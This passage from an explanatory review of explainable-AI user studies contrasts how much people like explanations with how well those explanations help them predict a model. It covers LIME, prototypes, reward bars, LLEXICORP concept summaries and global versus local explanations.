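People who had both kinds of explanation also opened fewer local ones, 2.7 on average compared with 9.3 for people who had only local explanations. Radensky and colleagues suspect that the interface design contributed to this, because people with both kinds could open only one local explanation at a time, while the local-only group could have as many open as they wanted.

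### Liking an explanation and predicting with it

People often like explanations that don't improve their predictions. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system gave its answer. LIME and Composite got the highest average ratings for tables (5.36 and 5.10), although Composite hardly improved predictions there. Prototype got the lowest rating for tables (4.20), yet it was the only method with a significant gain on edited inputs across tables and text.

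Hase and Bansal also checked whether people predicted better with the individual explanations they rated more highly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tables. These intervals are consistent with a modest link between ratings and accuracy, but they rule out one strong enough for ratings to replace a prediction test.

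The opposite mismatch appeared in the game studies. Septon and colleagues found that the bars improved people's answers, but people were no more satisfied with them than with the video summaries. In the driving game, satisfaction did not differ between the groups. A developer could not have identified the most useful explanation from satisfaction alone.

Ratings are still a common way to evaluate explanations. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) used them in *LLEXICORP* to evaluate a method that explains image classifications in words. The method finds the five internal features that contributed most to a prediction and collects pictures that strongly activate each one. A language model then names the features, describes where they appear in the photo and writes a summary. Viewers get example pictures of each feature and a map of where it appears in the photo, much like people who saw the full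 CRAFT explanation.

Twenty-one volunteers rated the explanations of eight photos. They agreed 75% of the time that the summary helped them understand the prediction. They found the explanation useful in 92% of cases for the most important concept, but in only 56% to 58% for the other four. They agreed in 61% of cases that the description matched the area highlighted on the map.

The volunteers saw the network's prediction from the start and never had to predict anything. The study also had no comparison group, so the ratings don't show how much of the approval came from the concepts and how much from fluent text about a label they already knew.

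In one of the paper's examples, a photo of a cheeseburger, the language model named one feature "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns". The map for this feature marked the French fries, and the text explanation was that fries are often served with cheeseburgers. This is plausible, but to predict the network, people would need to know whether fries without a burger, or a pile of matchsticks, would also push it towards "cheeseburger". They could rate the explanation highly without knowing this.

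*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) also measured people's impressions and found that AI-written explanations made them feel they understood charts about a model better, by an average of 0.36 for local charts and 0.32 for global ones. The difference between these increases was not significant (p = 0.80). Similar gains in perceived understanding do not mean that local and global charts are equally useful for predicting the model.

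### How much carries over to image concepts

In the game studies, Septon and colleagues' participants used explanations of single situations to work out an agent's general priorities, whereas participants in the zebra study used general information to predict single answers. The success of the bars therefore doesn't show that they would help people predict an agent's next move. That success is more relevant to the CRAFT experiment, where people also had to learn something general from a few explained images.

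Reward bars are also more exact than concept scores. They add up to the value the agent uses to choose its action, and the researchers defined the rewards before training. The ICS scores in the zebra study have neither advantage, so such scores may help people less than reward bars did.

The poor results for heatmaps in Pacman, on the other hand, may understate how well heatmaps work for images. Huber and colleagues point out that someone viewing a classified photo only has to identify the objects that contributed to the label. With an agent, the viewer also has to work out how the highlighted area affects a long-term strategy. The CRAFT maps also had the advantages of being still images and showing each concept separately.

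The type of data may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared four studies that added global explanations to local ones. The addition was useful in two of them and only made more work in the other two. The survey suggests that global explanations help people with numerical data, where they cannot easily see how each variable affects the result, but are needed less for text or images, which people can check for themselves. Four studies are too few to establish this, and the husky task is a counterexample, because global concepts helped even though people could see the snow in the images.

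People using other models and tasks probably also tend to neglect one of two explanations, because this depends more on their time and attention than on the type of model. The strength of this tendency likely depends on the interface. In the zebra study, the local scores appeared next to every image, and the instructions explained how to use them with the global ones. People who had to open the scores themselves, as in the recommender system, might have gained much less.
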